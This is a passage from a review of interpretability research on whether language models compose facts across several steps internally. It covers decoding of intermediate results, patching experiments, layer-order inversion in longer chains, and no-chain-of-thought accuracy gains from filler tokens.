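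*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning (2024)* reports that Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and other models fail to combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning, but can succeed when one of the facts is natural. If Zhang and colleagues are right, it should matter which fact is natural, because a model may have used a natural fact as a second step many times during its original training but never used an invented one.

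### Tasks that always look sequential

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, found the sequential pattern consistently, whereas Khandelwal and Pavlick did not. Yang, Li and colleagues decoded the last position of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 15 two-step tasks. When the task was to give a country's capital in lower case, the capitalised name peaked in the middle layers, and then the lower-case one overtook it.

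The wording of the prompts can't fully explain the disagreement. Khandelwal and Pavlick didn't name the relations, partly because doing so might push a model towards separate steps. But Yang, Li and colleagues also gave the model solved examples, five per prompt, without naming the relations or showing intermediate answers.

The choice of tasks is a more likely reason. None of the 15 tasks chains two facts about the world. In 11 of them, the second step changes the form or language of a word, for example by translating it or taking its first letter. In the other four, the model picks a word from a list and then applies a relation to it. One of these is to name the capital of the last of three countries, so its intermediate answer is the argument of capital_of. For most of these tasks, one would expect the pattern from the one-step experiments. Yang, Li and colleagues caution that they chose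 clearly distinguishable steps, which probably makes the stages easier to see.

They also tested whether a model learns the two steps from the examples separately. They averaged the vector at the last position across two-step prompts, inserted the average into one-step prompts without examples, and measured how much of the accuracy gained from five examples this recovered. In Llama 3.1 8B, a vector from the task of naming capital cities in lower case recovered 88 per cent of the gain for naming capital cities and 49 per cent for lower-casing. A vector from the task of naming a landmark's country in French recovered 93 per cent for finding the country but only 2 per cent for translation. The vectors therefore carry a reusable instruction for one step more reliably than for both.

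To test whether the wording matters, one could ask for the birth year of the director of *Cape Fear* in a full sentence and compare the rank of the director's name with its rank after ten bare examples. If the name ranked high only with the full sentence, the mechanism the model seems to use would depend on the prompt.

### Intermediate results at other positions

When Zahedi and colleagues asked for the capital of the state containing a US city, the state became readable before the capital at the last position in 92 per cent of cases. For cities elsewhere, the capital became readable no later than the country in 77 per cent of cases, which looks like a memorised direct link from the city to the capital.

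The edits suggest otherwise, because swapping the country at the city's position redirected the answer for these cities too. The swap worked best at layer 18, six layers before plain early decoding could typically find the country there. So the model can use an intermediate result even when the last position looks like direct recall. The score that Khandelwal and Pavlick use is less prone to this error because it covers several positions, but it relies on plain early decoding.

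The failed edits at the last position are less conclusive. When Zahedi and colleagues replaced "Texas" with "California" there, the model answered "California" instead of "Sacramento". The edit may have been made at too late a layer, or in a form that only made "California" more likely as the next word. The Jacobian lens they used, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measures effects on later positions as well as on the next word, so the same direction can both inform later steps and make the model say the word.

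### Three or more facts

With longer chains, the final answer can appear at an earlier layer than the steps that should lead to it. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used patchscopes on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B with questions that need two, three or four facts. It compared the layer where the first intermediate result appears at the subject's position with the layer where the answer appears at the last position. The table gives the average layers for Llama 3 8B, without filtering out noisy readings.

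| Facts needed | First intermediate result, subject's position | Final answer, last position |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

The expected order holds for two-step questions but reverses for four-step questions. Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many associated facts at once and later attention layers select among them. This resembles the additive account of single-fact recall, in which partial evidence adds up.

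The answer can appear early without the model having worked it out. If a chain ends in a common answer, such as a large country, the words of the last relation may be enough to prompt it, and the patchscope may then amplify the effect. The inversion remained in Llama after the researchers' filtering, but comparing the right answer with other plausible answers of the same type would show how specific the early signal is.

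Larger models have become much better at such questions. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested models that had to answer immediately, without writing out steps. GPT-4 answered 9.7 per cent of two-step questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent. On three-step questions, they scored 3.9 and 34 per cent. Greenblatt designed the questions to make memorised links unlikely, for example by asking who won a Nobel Prize in the year given by 1900 plus an element's atomic number.

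Part of the gain came from filler tokens. Gemini's accuracy on two-step questions rose from 46 to 60 per cent when the prompt ended by counting from 1 to 300. Filler tokens add positions but no layers, so if the model completes the first step in too late a layer, they can't fix this as back-patching does, by moving the resulting vector to an earlier layer. The improvement therefore suggests that at least some failures have another cause. Decoding the filler positions in an open model would show whether the intermediate result appears there before the model answers.
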